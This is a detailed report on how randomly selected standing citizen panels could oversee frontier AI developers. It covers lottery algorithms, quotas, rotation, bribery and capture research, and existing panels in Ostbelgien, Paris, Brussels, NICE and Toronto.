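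### As random as possible

Equal chances don't determine which people serve together. In the example, LEXIMIN could use just three pairs: Ana with Carl, Beth with Dan, and Eva with Finn. Everyone's chance is one in three, but Ana can never serve with Dan. On a real panel, the same effect can accidentally make some traits nearly always appear together.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, set a different aim, which is to maximise entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. If *p* is the probability of a particular panel, the entropy of the lottery is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all possible panels. When quotas are the only restriction, entropy is highest if every valid panel is equally likely.

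The method is easy to describe to a politician. It amounts to drawing 100 names from the pool and starting again if they don't meet the quotas. Since this could take impractically long, the algorithm uses a shortcut. It goes through the pool person by person and counts how many valid panels include or exclude each one, given the choices it has already made. It uses these counts to set the probability of adding that person. When there are too many quotas to count this way, it handles some by counting and checks the rest by trial and error.

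A third version keeps LEXIMIN's chances for each person and makes everything else as random as possible. The table shows how likely each pair in the example is to be chosen.

| Pair | LEXIMIN, using three pairs | Maximum entropy | LEXIMIN's chances with maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Carl | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Ana and Dan | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Beth and Carl | 0 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Beth and Dan | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
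| Eva and Finn | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

De Azevedo and Gölz tried these methods on 86 real selection problems, mainly from Britain, Canada and Australia. Panels from the maximum-entropy method contained about 11% more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's. They also did better on traits without a quota. To test this, the researchers deleted one quota, such as age, ran the lottery and checked whether the panel still met it. In some cases, none of the few panels LEXIMIN used met the deleted quota.

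The maximum-entropy method is also harder to cheat. Volunteers report their own traits, and under LEXIMIN a group that lies strategically in a large enough pool can almost guarantee one of its members a seat. Maximum entropy keeps the gain from lying as small as any method can, though the proof relies on assumptions about the pool. Frontier developers would have more reason to cheat than people with a stake in a local issue such as cycle lanes. Checking volunteers' documents would help verify age and address, but would help less with traits such as ethnicity.

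These gains come with a lower chance of selection for the unluckiest volunteer, averaging 3.4% over 47 of the cases, compared with 8% under LEXIMIN. The combined version avoids most of this loss and keeps nearly all the variety, but it finished within the time limit on only 48 of the 86 problems. The plain version finished 78, and the eight it didn't finish all had quotas on at least eight traits.

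A public draw is harder too, because a short list of panels cannot cover the full range of possibilities. With 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, a person's chance of being drawn from the list could differ from their true chance by up to 2.5 percentage points, which is half of a true chance of 5%. The combined version still looks like the best choice for an AI panel when a computer can finish the calculation, since it is fair to individuals and leaves less to luck.

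### When members drop out

Months can pass between the lottery and the first meeting, and some members never turn up. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) looked at 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities and those with the least education or less permanent housing dropped out most. A panel that matches the population when it is drawn can therefore underrepresent these groups by its first meeting.

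Organisers keep alternates ready because some members leave when it is too late to recruit replacements. Some organisers choose a complete duplicate panel with the same quotas, but this is wasteful because it provides many alternates for the kinds of people who rarely leave.

Assos and colleagues instead use records of earlier assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out. Their algorithm simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would, on average, come closest to restoring the quotas. When the estimates were right, a group of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as having the entire pool on call.

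The results were less clear for the actual dropouts from three American assemblies. A simpler version that treated all members as equally likely to leave did best in two of the three, probably because the estimates of each member's chance of leaving were poor. One of those two assemblies had only one dropout, so that result is weak evidence. Both versions still mostly beat the methods organisers use now.

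The drawback is that the algorithm picks the best set of alternates instead of drawing lots. It may therefore favour people who seem unlikely to drop out, and someone who understands it could exploit this to get onto the panel. The researchers suggest drawing lots among sets that are almost equally good. How alternates are chosen would matter more for Frazier's two-year council than for a two-week assembly, since more members will leave over two years. A standing panel also has to stay balanced as each group of members replaces the last.

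### What quotas miss

Quotas apply to one trait at a time, so a panel could meet its quotas of half women and half graduates even if every woman on it were a graduate and no man were. Setting a quota for each combination of traits is impractical, because six traits with three values each make 729 groups (3⁶), and a panel of 100 would leave at least 629 of them empty.

Attitudes are a bigger problem. The Good Council used LEXIMIN, and its members closely matched the Austrian population across 35 categories. But when Disslbacher and colleagues compared unsuccessful volunteers with a separate population survey, they found that the people who volunteered were more politically active and more supportive of redistribution than Austrians in general. An heiress who campaigns against wealth inequality had set up the council, so people who disliked redistribution had less reason to apply. An invitation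 to discuss AI's catastrophic risks could attract worried people in the same way, and one about its opportunities could attract enthusiasts.

Some organisers also set quotas for attitudes, according to DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, suggest balancing members by their views on privacy in "consent assemblies", which would decide on the public's behalf whether companies may use people's data, for instance to train AI.

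For an AI panel, a survey could show how many people are hopeful, worried or indifferent about AI. But volunteers can lie about their opinions more easily than about their age. Whoever writes the question also decides which disagreement the panel reflects, since a question about jobs would produce a different panel from one about human extinction. It seems sensible to use one or two broad questions and publish them with the survey results before the draw.

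Quotas are unlikely ever to cover some differences between members and the population. Bechtold and colleagues measured how much control people believe they have over their lives. Assembly members averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.50 in a population survey. The letter about unheard voices narrowed this gap, but most of it remained.

No quota can correct for willingness to take part, because everyone in the pool has agreed to serve. Compulsory service, as on a jury, would come closer to correcting for it. The blog post *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* notes that some advocates of in-depth deliberation think compulsion would be "disastrous", since a lawmaking body could hardly work with conscripts. People might tolerate a weekend of compulsory service, but few would accept two years.

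### A nation, the world or a product's users

It is easiest to draw an AI panel from a single nation, which usually has address lists for the invitations, a census for setting the quotas, and a government that can act on the panel's conclusions. But an American panel would leave out most of the people an American model could harm.

A worldwide draw would include them, but no list of everyone exists, so AIRA's drafters proposed picking random points on a map. Self-selection may also get worse. In *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*, Ballangé (2025) uses the European Union's citizens' panels to argue that inequalities of education, gender and background often grow when panels go beyond one country, especially if the subject is complex or unfamiliar. Advanced AI is complex and unfamiliar to most people.

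Organisers who are short of time can recruit from polling companies' lists of volunteers, an option described in *3. Representative*, a guide from the British public participation charity Involve. But people on those lists have already chosen to answer surveys, so panel members select themselves twice, first by joining the list and again by agreeing to serve.

Drawing panel members from a product's users would be easy because the company already has their contact details. This would suit decisions that mainly affect users, such as how a chatbot should talk about religion, but not a decision to release a model that can break into hospital networks, because that model could harm patients who have never used a chatbot. The company would also control the list and might be the only one that knew its users' characteristics, so outsiders could not check whether the panel met its quotas.

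Kyi and colleagues want their assemblies to represent the people affected by a use of data, which is a better rule than counting customers. By that rule, most decisions about training and release call for the widest draw organisers can manage. For now, this usually means a national draw, perhaps with local assemblies linked to it by lottery.

### People with money in AI

Citizens' assemblies normally exclude politicians and anyone with a personal or professional interest in the subject, as Kyi and colleagues explain. Companies can send representatives to argue their case, but not to sit as members.

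Employees of frontier developers should be easy to exclude, and a national draw would rarely reach them anyway. Suppose a developer has 5,000 American employees and the organisers invite 10,000 of about 260 million American adults. On average, about 0.2 of those employees would be invited. Open sign-up lacks this protection because a company could ask its whole staff to register.

Conflicts of interest are harder to judge for shareholders than for employees. Many people own a little of Google or Microsoft through a pension fund, often without knowing it. Excluding all of them would remove much of the middle class and defeat the purpose of the quotas. A workable rule might exclude employees, contractors, close relatives of either, and anyone who directly owns more than a modest amount of shares in a developer or its main suppliers. Other members would only have to declare any shares they own.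 Organisers should apply the rule before the lottery, so that late exclusions don't upset the panel's balance.

The rule should not cover people whom AI affects in other ways. An illustrator losing work to image generators has a financial interest in the outcome, and so does a shopkeeper who saves money with a chatbot. If organisers excluded everyone like them, the panel would have no experience of what it was deciding.

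## Rotating members: terms, turnover and memory

When members of a standing panel chosen by lottery leave, others have to replace them. The organisers have to decide how long members serve, how many leave at once, whether former members may return and how new members learn what happened before they joined.

### Ten years of a 24-seat panel

Suppose a panel, like the Citizens' Council in German-speaking Belgium, has 24 members who serve for 18 months, with eight replaced every six months. Just after a change, eight members are new, eight have served six months and eight have served a year, an average of six months. Just before the next change, everyone has served six months longer, so the average is 12 months.

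All 24 members are new on the first day, so eight have to leave after six months and another eight after a year to start the rotation. Over ten years, 176 people serve on the panel, counting the original 24 and the eight who join at each of 19 changes.

The table compares this with replacing everyone at once and with a permanent board whose members never leave.

| | Eight leave every six months | All 24 leave every 18 months | Permanent board |
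|---|---|---|---|
| Average experience just after a change | 6 months | None | No changes |
| Average experience just before the next | 12 months | 18 months | Ten years by the end of the decade |
| New members at each change | 8 | 24 | No changes |
| People who serve in ten years | 176 | 168 | 24 |

Over a full cycle, members average nine months' experience in both rotating panels. Staggering ensures that, on every day after the first, someone on the panel has done the job before. If members serve *T* months and *k* equal groups take turns to leave, average experience rises from *T*(*k* − 1)/2*k* just after a change to *T*(*k* + 1)/2*k* just before the next. Replacing four people every three months would narrow the range to between 7.5 and 10.5 months, but the organisers would have to hold lotteries and train newcomers twice as often.

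Staggering doesn't lengthen the panel's memory, though. Suppose a developer assures the panel in January, just after a change of members, that its new model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. After the July change, 16 of the 24 people who heard this are still members. Eight remain the following January, and none remain by the July after that.

Longer terms would keep these witnesses on the panel, but fewer people can commit to three years than to 18 months, and more members would drop out. Very short terms waste effort on training. If learning the subject takes three months, the length of Frazier's briefing, newcomers spend a sixth of an 18-month term on it and half of a six-month term.

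### Coming back for a second term

Reappointment would let a panel keep its best members, but someone has to decide who they are. If the secretariat or the developer decides, members have a reason to please it. A short term that others can renew may therefore leave members less independent than a long, non-renewable one. European governments reached this conclusion about judges of the European Court of Human Rights, who since 2010 have served a single nine-year term instead of renewable six-year terms. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, serve short, renewable terms.

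The safest rule for a citizen panel is to limit each member to one term. Former members could perhaps re-enter the lottery after several years, since nobody can use random selection to reward them for loyalty.

A single term also removes one incentive to work hard. Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, found that American state legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less on committees and missed more votes when term limits barred them from running again. Every member of a single-term panel is in this position from the first day. Citizens who never sought office may behave differently from politicians at the end of a career, but publishing attendance and paying members for the sessions they attend would still be sensible.

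### Sharing seats between panels

Rotation can also give seats to groups that are too small to earn one on a single panel. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) gives an example in which a population consists of four groups and a panel has four seats, so each quarter of the population earns one seat. The two smallest groups each make up an eighth of the population. They are each entitled to half a seat, so they can take turns holding a full one.

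| Group | Share of population | First panel | Second panel | Both panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Individuals can have equal chances too. In a population of 800, group A has 400 people and four of the eight seats, while group D has 100 people and one seat. Everyone's chance of serving on one of the two panels is 1%.

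Kalaycı and Micha turn the example into three requirements for a series of panels:

- on each panel of *k* seats, every group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population has a representative;
- the same rule applies to the running total, so that after two panels of four seats, a group needs only an eighth of the population to be due a representative;
- everyone has the same chance of serving at some point in the series.

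Their model places people in a space where the distance between two people measures how badly one would represent the other. An organiser might calculate this distance from age, region, occupation and so on. Any large enough set of people can count as a group, so there is no fixed list of groups. A panel will rarely contain someone close to everybody in a group, so the guarantees limit how far away the nearest panel member can be.

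The distance from a group member to the nearest panel member is measured relative to the group's spread. The unit is the group's radius, which is the distance between its farthest member and the person in the population most central to the group. A factor of 19 guarantees that at least one person in the group has a panel member within 19 radii. This guarantee is loose, because a panel member 19 radii away may have little in common with the group.

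The easiest approach is to make each panel and the whole series representative, without requiring the same of the running total after each panel. To fill four panels of 24, the method first draws 96 people who represent the population. It sorts them into 24 sets of four similar people, then randomly assigns one person from each set to each panel. Every panel is roughly a small copy of the 96, and the guarantee does not weaken with more panels. But a group that was due a seat by the second panel might have to wait until the fourth.

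Protecting the running total as well is much harder. Kalaycı and Micha have a method for panels of equal size, but its guarantee for each panel can weaken about fourfold with every panel in the series. The factor grows in line with 4ⁿ for n panels, which is 16 for two panels, 1,024 for five and more than a million for ten. These are worst cases, and real panels would probably do far better, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful for a long series.

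Another of their methods keeps every running total within a factor of 19, however many panels there are, but gives up the guarantee for individual panels. A later panel could then leave out even a large group because earlier panels had included it. That would be hard to defend for AI oversight, since people with no representative on the panel that approves a release cannot vote on that release a year later. Nobody yet knows whether a method can protect both each panel and the running total without its guarantees weakening as the number of panels grows.

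In the model, all the members change each time and nobody serves twice, whereas a staggered panel of 24 always consists of its three latest intakes of eight. Every three consecutive intakes would need to be representative together, and Kalaycı and Micha leave the question of consecutive panels open. Their methods also require the number of panels to be known in advance, but a standing panel has no planned end.

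For now, organisers could choose each intake so that the eight newcomers and the 16 remaining members meet the quotas together. They could also publish a running count of which small groups are due a seat. With 176 members in ten years, a group with about 0.6% of the population would be due one seat. Its member would serve for 18 months, and the group would be unrepresented for the other eight and a half years. Taking turns is fair when the decisions are about equally important, but the decision on one dangerous release could matter more than all the panel's other decisions in a decade.

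### Bribes between strangers

Advocates of rotation also expect it to prevent capture. Berg, Chwalisz and colleagues (2023), in *The European Citizens' Assembly*, propose a European Union assembly of several hundred members, a third of whom would change every four months. They argue that its members "do not have time to be captured" by lobbies.

Arithmetic gives this some support. A company that wanted a lasting majority on a permanent board of 24 would have to win over 13 people once. To hold 13 seats on the staggered panel for ten years, it would have to win over at least 87 people, any of whom might report it, because those seats amount to 1,560 months of service and each person serves at most 18 months.

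The economist Klaus Abbink tested how rotation affects bribery in a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) reports the experiment, and an earlier working paper, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), gives the design and results in full. The participants, most of them students, played for real money. Half played firms and half played public officials, but the instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery.

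In each of 30 rounds, a firm could pay a fee of two talers, the game's currency, to offer an official a bribe of up to nine talers. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount, and there was a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. The official then chose between two decisions. The honest one paid her and the firm 36 talers each. The corrupt one paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and cost each of the other 16 people in the session three talers. The official could keep the bribe and still decide honestly, so the firm had to trust her.

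Abbink compared 18 pairs from an earlier experiment, who stayed together for all 30 rounds, with 54 people whom the computer paired afresh each round. Rotation cut the average offer from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%.

The firms' behaviour helps explain why. In fixed pairs, they offered an average of 3.43 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, so officials could expect a reward for cooperating. With rotation, the difference was only 1.20 talers, and the money usually went to a different official.

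Later experiments mostly agree, but differ somewhat on whose behaviour changes. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020), officials in both countries returned fewer favours under rotation, but firms reduced their bribes significantly only in Germany. In *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2019), officials had committed to returning any favour they accepted. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer. *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014), a Czech experiment, contradicts the others. It tested different gaps between rotations in a modified version of Abbink's game and found less bribery when nobody rotated.

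Even the favourable results may not carry over to a citizen panel. Abbink's players changed partners every round, but a panel member who meets the same developer monthly for 18 months is more like the players he kept in fixed pairs. The players acting as officials also decided alone and in secret, while a panel member has one of 24 votes.

### Inspectors and auditors

There is less evidence from real workplaces. Bergin (2023), in *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, reviewed staff rotation in customs services and found that support for it came almost entirely from economic models and laboratory experiments. In one encouraging anecdote, Moldova moved 80% of the staff at a customs office in 2002, and the customs service reported that the office collected more in a week than it had in the previous month. But Serbian smuggling networks in the 1990s quickly adapted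 to officials' new postings, and several rounds of rotation failed to stop corruption at a customs station in Shenzhen, China. Some officials may even take more bribes if they expect to move soon, because they have less time to profit.

Better evidence comes from factory inspections. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), Ball, Siemsen and Shah examined 4,767 visits to medical device plants by the US Food and Drug Administration. They estimated that rotating the inspectors could prevent about 100 product recalls a year, or 20%, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). This is a projection from past records, not a trial result. An appendix to their paper shows that only 171 visits were an inspector's third to the same plant, and later visits were rarer still, so the data provide little evidence about relationships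 that last for years.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before, and also when they had less experience or training. So auditing improves with experience and training but gets worse when auditors know the supplier well.

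In financial auditing, however, *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and found no sign that long relationships made it more likely. Companies with something to hide might change auditors, which could explain part of the result. But new auditors might also miss things because they don't yet understand the business.

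An inspector who moves to another plant takes her skills with her, but when panel members' terms end, the panel loses their knowledge of the job as well as their familiarity with the developer. Rotating members between developers during their terms could help. Twenty-four members could form three teams, each with a mix of newer and longer-serving members, and each team could examine a different developer for six months before they swapped. In 18 months, every member would examine each of the three developers once. However, no team would follow a developer long enough to notice slow changes.

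### What happened when legislators had to leave

In the early 1990s, 21 American states made turnover in their legislatures compulsory by adopting term limits, typically six to 12 years in a chamber. Supporters hoped to replace career politicians with ordinary citizens.

Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 for *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006). Term limits had almost no effect on what kinds of people won seats, but they shifted influence from party leaders and committee chairs to governors and the bureaucracy. An earlier survey by three of the same researchers suggested that legislative staff might be gaining influence too.

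These surveys record what legislators thought about influence, which is weaker evidence than records of what governments did. Kousser (2005), in *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, looked at budgets and found that legislatures with term limits had become weaker in negotiations with governors. The effect on lobbyists' influence is less clear, because newcomers need information that lobbyists are glad to supply, but lobbyists also lose relationships they spent years building.

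Even the strictest of these limits are four times as long as an 18-month panel term. Panel members would have an easier task in one respect, because they would study one subject while legislators deal with everything from prisons to school funding. But a developer's staff would know far more about that subject than they did. Rotation seems to discourage private deals and cosy relationships while making members more dependent on whoever can explain things to them. That dependence may be the greater danger for an AI panel, because a developer that controls the information members receive can influence them without bribery.

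### The people who stay

The secretariat also stays when members leave. After five years, its director would have trained ten intakes and would be the only person present who remembered the first release. Berg and colleagues give their European assembly a secretariat and technical staff but set no term for either.

Bergin describes an economic model in which this can defeat rotation. When officials move often, individual firms may find it too expensive to build a relationship with each new one. A middleman who stays in place can build the relationship once and sell access to many firms, which under some conditions produces more corruption than before. Faster rotation can discourage the middleman, who has to start again with each new official. It would not work against a disloyal secretariat, which meets every new member as part of its job. In Mexico, a customs secretary sold the secret rotation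 schedule to criminal groups.

Athens had the same difficulty with its clerks. In *Against Nicomachus*, a speech from about 399 BC, the speechwriter Lysias attacks a clerk whom the city had given four months to write out its laws. Nicomachus kept the job for six years, and the prosecution accused him of adding and deleting laws for money. We don't know the verdict, and prosecutors exaggerate. But the speech mentions that Athens already had a remedy, a rule that no under-clerk could serve the same board of officials twice.

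Applying that rule to a modern secretariat would remove the last people with any experience. A compromise is to give senior staff one fixed term, several times longer than a member's. The US Comptroller General, whose office investigates federal spending for Congress, serves a single 15-year term. A panel's director might serve six years, which would still cover 12 intakes. Members should also be able to dismiss the director, because otherwise the company or ministry that hired the director could end up controlling the panel.

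Members and staff should have to wait before they can work for a developer. Rotation sends 16 people a year back to the job market, and a developer could reward a helpful member with a contract without discussing it beforehand.

### Handing over

The developer's staff will remember what they told earlier members, so the panel needs its own record. Departing members could keep a log of every important assurance from the developer, with the date, the evidence and whether it proved true. When the developer applied to release its next model, the panel would start by reviewing the log. Members should write it themselves, because otherwise the secretariat would decide what new members learn about past assurances.

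Some of what members learn is hard to write down, such as which executive became evasive under questioning. The eight departing members could therefore attend for another month without a vote. The panel could also call former members as witnesses, and there would be 152 of them after ten years.

Turnover also increases the risk of leaks, because 176 people would see the panel's papers over the decade, more than seven times as many as on a permanent board. The panel could limit this risk by keeping dangerous methods out of its papers and log. Members would need to know that a method worked and how much damage it could do, but they would rarely need to know how to carry it out.

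## Standing citizen panels already at work

Several public authorities answer to a rotating citizen panel, and others have tried it, but no frontier developer does. Researchers have most closely followed the panel in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium. The region has about 80,000 inhabitants and makes its own laws on subjects such as education and care. Its parliament has 25 members, most of whom have another job.

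### The Ostbelgien model

The parliament set up its Permanent Citizens' Dialogue by decree, the regional form of a law, on 25 February 2019. Niessen and Reuchamps (2019), in *Der permanente Bürgerdialog in der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft*, trace the idea partly to a 2017 trial in which 20 people chosen by lottery discussed childcare. Both helped design the model and belong to the university team that has studied it since, so much of the research comes from people with a stake in its success.

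A Citizens' Council of 24 chooses the topic, words the question by a two-thirds majority and later checks what politicians did with the answers. For each topic, a separate citizens' assembly of 25 to 50 people hears experts, deliberates and writes recommendations. Anyone aged 16 or over who holds no public office can be drawn for an assembly, and a stratified lottery matches members to the population by age, gender, residence and social background. A second lottery draws Council members from people who have already sat in an assembly. They know the process, but because they have volunteered twice, they may be even more interested in politics than assembly members.

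An assembly needs consensus or a four-fifths majority to make a recommendation. Its recommendations cannot be binding because the Belgian constitution reserves lawmaking for parliament and government. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* (Junius, 2025) explains that parliament must discuss the recommendations with the assembly and publicly justify every refusal. One of the designers told Junius that they gave the Council control of the agenda because they thought the choice of topic was especially open to manipulation from above.

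Politicians have since taken back some of that choice. When parliament amended the decree after five years, it allowed its Bureau, on which every party sits, to propose topics. The Council can pick from three suggestions, according to BRF, the region's public broadcaster. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least one of the topics the Council chooses must now come from the Bureau. Politicians may take more notice of recommendations on a topic they proposed. But Velghe and colleagues, who work with Niessen and Reuchamps, warn that parliament's influence over the agenda needs watching.

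The amendments also reduced the workload. The original plan was for one to three assemblies a year, but staff and Council members could not follow up on several sets of recommendations at once. The decree now provides for five assemblies in each five-year parliament. A third of the Council's members leave after each assembly, instead of every six months. With one assembly a year, a full term would last about three years, twice as long as before.

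### How care homes got residents' councils

In 2019 the Council's first call for topics brought in 23 proposals from the public. The Council judged 13 of them relevant and within the region's powers, and put those to the public for signatures. Only two, care and inclusive education, got enough signatures. The Council chose care for the first assembly and asked how to improve conditions for both care workers and the people they look after.

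The pandemic interrupted the assembly and reduced attendance, but members eventually agreed on 14 recommendations. The sixth was that care home residents should take part in the homes' decisions. Politicians liked the principle but wanted to apply it only to future projects, to avoid reorganising every existing home. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, class this as acceptance with a minor change.

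When parliament held its closing debate on the care assembly, BRF listed mandatory councils of relatives and residents among the recommendations already in force. All residential and care centres now have relatives' councils, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for more public participation. The final rule therefore seems to have gone further than parliament's first response, which would have exempted existing homes.

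How much power residents gained is less certain. The assembly had asked for residents themselves to take part in decisions. *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), a case study by the British charity Carnegie UK, describes family members joining the boards of assisted-living facilities. A board seat would give family members a vote, whereas a residents' council may only be able to advise.

### What parliament did with the rest

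Gebauer and colleagues sorted parliament's responses to the first two assemblies, covering 13 of the 14 recommendations on care and all 31 on inclusive education.

| Response | Care | Inclusive education |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 2 | 6 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| "This already exists" | 4 | 5 |
| Refused | 0 | 9 |

Parliament accepted 15 of the 44 recommendations in full or with minor changes. Another 11 changed so much that some no longer served their original purpose. For example, the care assembly wanted several training routes for nurses, with easy transfers between them. Politicians replied that they could not act without the French- and Dutch-speaking communities and that standards might fall. They offered instead to make entry easier for students who already had a lower care qualification.

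Parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies "in whole or in modified form", according to Mehr Demokratie, which relies on an official report. That total counts small and large changes alike. Some recommendations matched reforms the government was already planning, so the assemblies can hardly take credit for those.

Other results are easier to see, such as the region's scholarship scheme for nursing students and its advisory board for people with disabilities. Carnegie UK also credits the assemblies with a ban on smartphones in schools. One group proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later one argued for a total ban, and the total ban took effect in 2025.

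Many of the rejected ideas on inclusive education were ones that politicians thought other recommendations already covered, or were mainly symbolic, such as themed days. Nobody had briefed the panel members on the region's powers or existing policy. Parliament could also reject a proposal on patient files because another level of government was responsible for them. A developer would give an AI panel similar answers. It might say that a test already exists or that only its cloud supplier can make a change. Panel members would therefore need to know beforehand what the company already does and what it controls.

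Follow-up was sometimes tense. Some Council members resigned after meeting an official about dual education, which combines work with classes, because they found him "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage". At a later parliamentary meeting, they were accused of having given up. Politicians then began inviting the Council to committee meetings more often. Gebauer and colleagues saw no comparable dispute over the second assembly, although parliament refused nearly a third of its recommendations. Members seem to have accepted refusals more readily when they had talked to the politicians first, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of their influence.

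The closer contact has lasted. The Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss III* (2025) lists three Council members among the guests at a hearing on emotional skills in schools on 22 May 2025. The sixth assembly had made recommendations on that subject six months earlier.

### Who really runs it

A small permanent secretariat of parliamentary civil servants supports both citizen bodies. Officially, the Council supervises the secretariat, chooses experts and facilitators, and monitors parliament's promises. Junius interviewed 17 people in 2023, including Council and assembly members, designers and a parliamentary official, and found that the secretariat did most of this work.

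The secretariat draws up the list of experts, and the Council had always approved it. The Council also asked the secretariat to track the recommendations, because members meet only once a month for a small payment. One member called the tracking a full-time job. A parliamentary official admitted to Junius that the staff's subtle power sometimes felt uncomfortable.

Junius studied how easily someone could capture the process, and did not find that anyone had. He thought the bodies' checks on each other offered some protection. Participants and outside academics complained that an early facilitator was steering the discussion, and they got him replaced after a meeting with all sides. The Council can also ask parliament's Bureau to remove an assembly member with a conflict of interest, though it had never done so.

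The process was least protected after the assembly had finished. Tired members often skipped the meetings with politicians, and those who went were mostly older, highly educated men. A stratified lottery is of limited use if the people who defend the recommendations are not a cross-section of the assembly. The media also paid little attention to the recommendations, so parliament could reject one with little public scrutiny. An AI panel would probably attract more media coverage, but also more lobbying.

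### From call for topics to final vote

The fifth assembly, on the integration of immigrants, shows how long a full cycle can take. The dates come from Mehr Demokratie's *You can never do enough for integration*:

- May 2022: the Council asks for topics;
- January 2023: it chooses integration;
- April to June 2023: 28 members meet in five sessions and agree on 27 recommendations;
- November 2023: parliament publishes its response;
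- March 2025: parliament debates what the government has done.

The cycle took 34 months, and some measures came later. A new German course and a mentoring programme to help immigrants into work began in January 2026. The government has carried out other recommendations only partly or not at all. BRF reported that in the March debate, José Grommes of the ProDG party told colleagues that the dialogue was not a wish list. One speaker, Mechtilde Neuens, had taken part in the dialogue before she became a member of parliament.

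Later assemblies have moved a little faster. The sixth submitted its recommendations in November 2024, and the full parliament adopted the final report on 30 March 2026, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss II*. The seventh, on life in old age, made its recommendations in November 2025 and met the committees to discuss their responses on 4 March 2026, according to the parliament's records. Four months for a first response would be quick enough for a panel revising a model constitution every two years, but far too slow for one deciding whether a company may release a finished model next week.

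### Paris and Brussels

In 2021 the Paris city council created a larger assembly with a more direct route to a vote. Its 100 members, aged 16 or over, are chosen by lottery with quotas and serve for about a year. They can write a citizens' bill with help from city staff and councillors, and the elected council then votes on it. In July 2024 the council passed the first such bill, a set of 20 measures on homelessness.

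A bill is harder to shelve than a list of recommendations, because councillors have to vote for or against a specific text. But panel members who need help with drafting may drop ideas that officials call unworkable, which would leave no record of a refusal. In Ostbelgien, politicians usually change a recommendation after the assembly has published it, so outsiders can compare the two versions.

The Brussels region started a permanent climate assembly in 2023. Each yearly cycle has about 100 residents chosen by lottery, and the first dealt with housing. Some members stay on to choose the next assembly's topic and monitor the government's response. The assembly resembles Ostbelgien's Council but covers only one field of policy. A standing AI panel would have a similarly narrow subject, which should help new members continue the previous group's work.

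Brussels also shows that a duty to respond can achieve less when politics stalls. The region had no full government for more than a year and a half after its June 2024 election. A caretaker government could receive recommendations but was poorly placed to promise new money or laws. Velghe and colleagues think Ostbelgien's decree protects its dialogue beyond the next election by making the assemblies compulsory. They are less sure about permanent citizen bodies in Brussels and Wallonia.

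The German city of Aachen also set up a permanent assembly in 2023 and holds a new lottery every year. For the 2025 round it contacted 3,500 people to fill 56 places, according to Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution*.

### Medicines and tall buildings

Two earlier panels worked on more technical subjects. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges which treatments offer the English health service good value. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 people who served for up to three years, with about a third leaving each year. Members applied for places instead of being invited at random, and an outside organisation selected them to reflect the population.

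NICE asked the Council about the value judgements behind NICE's decisions, such as whether a patient's age should count, rather than asking it to assess individual medicines. Most members thought NICE should not value health more highly at one age than another, but could consider age when it affected how well a treatment worked or how risky it was. NICE included this distinction in its published principles on social value judgements.

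NICE did not always follow the Council. In 2006 most members supported some form of the "rule of rescue", the idea that society should spend more than usual to save an identifiable person from imminent death. NICE declined to adopt the rule, reasoning that extra money for that patient would leave less for other patients whose names nobody knew.

For *Citizens at the Centre* (2006), researchers led by Celia Davies of the Open University observed the early meetings. They found that members at first spent little time deliberating together. Presentations and exercises filled much of the programme, and discussion improved as the organisers changed it. A panel can therefore have a sensible task and representative members and still not deliberate much.

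NICE's division of labour fits Dahl's distinction between technical and moral knowledge, and it would also suit some AI decisions. But NICE chose the questions its citizen panel considered, and a developer with the same power could ask a panel about a chatbot's tone and never about weapons.

Toronto's city planners ran a panel from 2015. They sent about 12,000 invitations and chose 28 members by lottery from the people who volunteered. The members served for two years, and a second panel of 32 followed. Members spent several days learning about planning before they advised staff on citywide plans and design guidelines, such as those for making tall buildings suitable for children.

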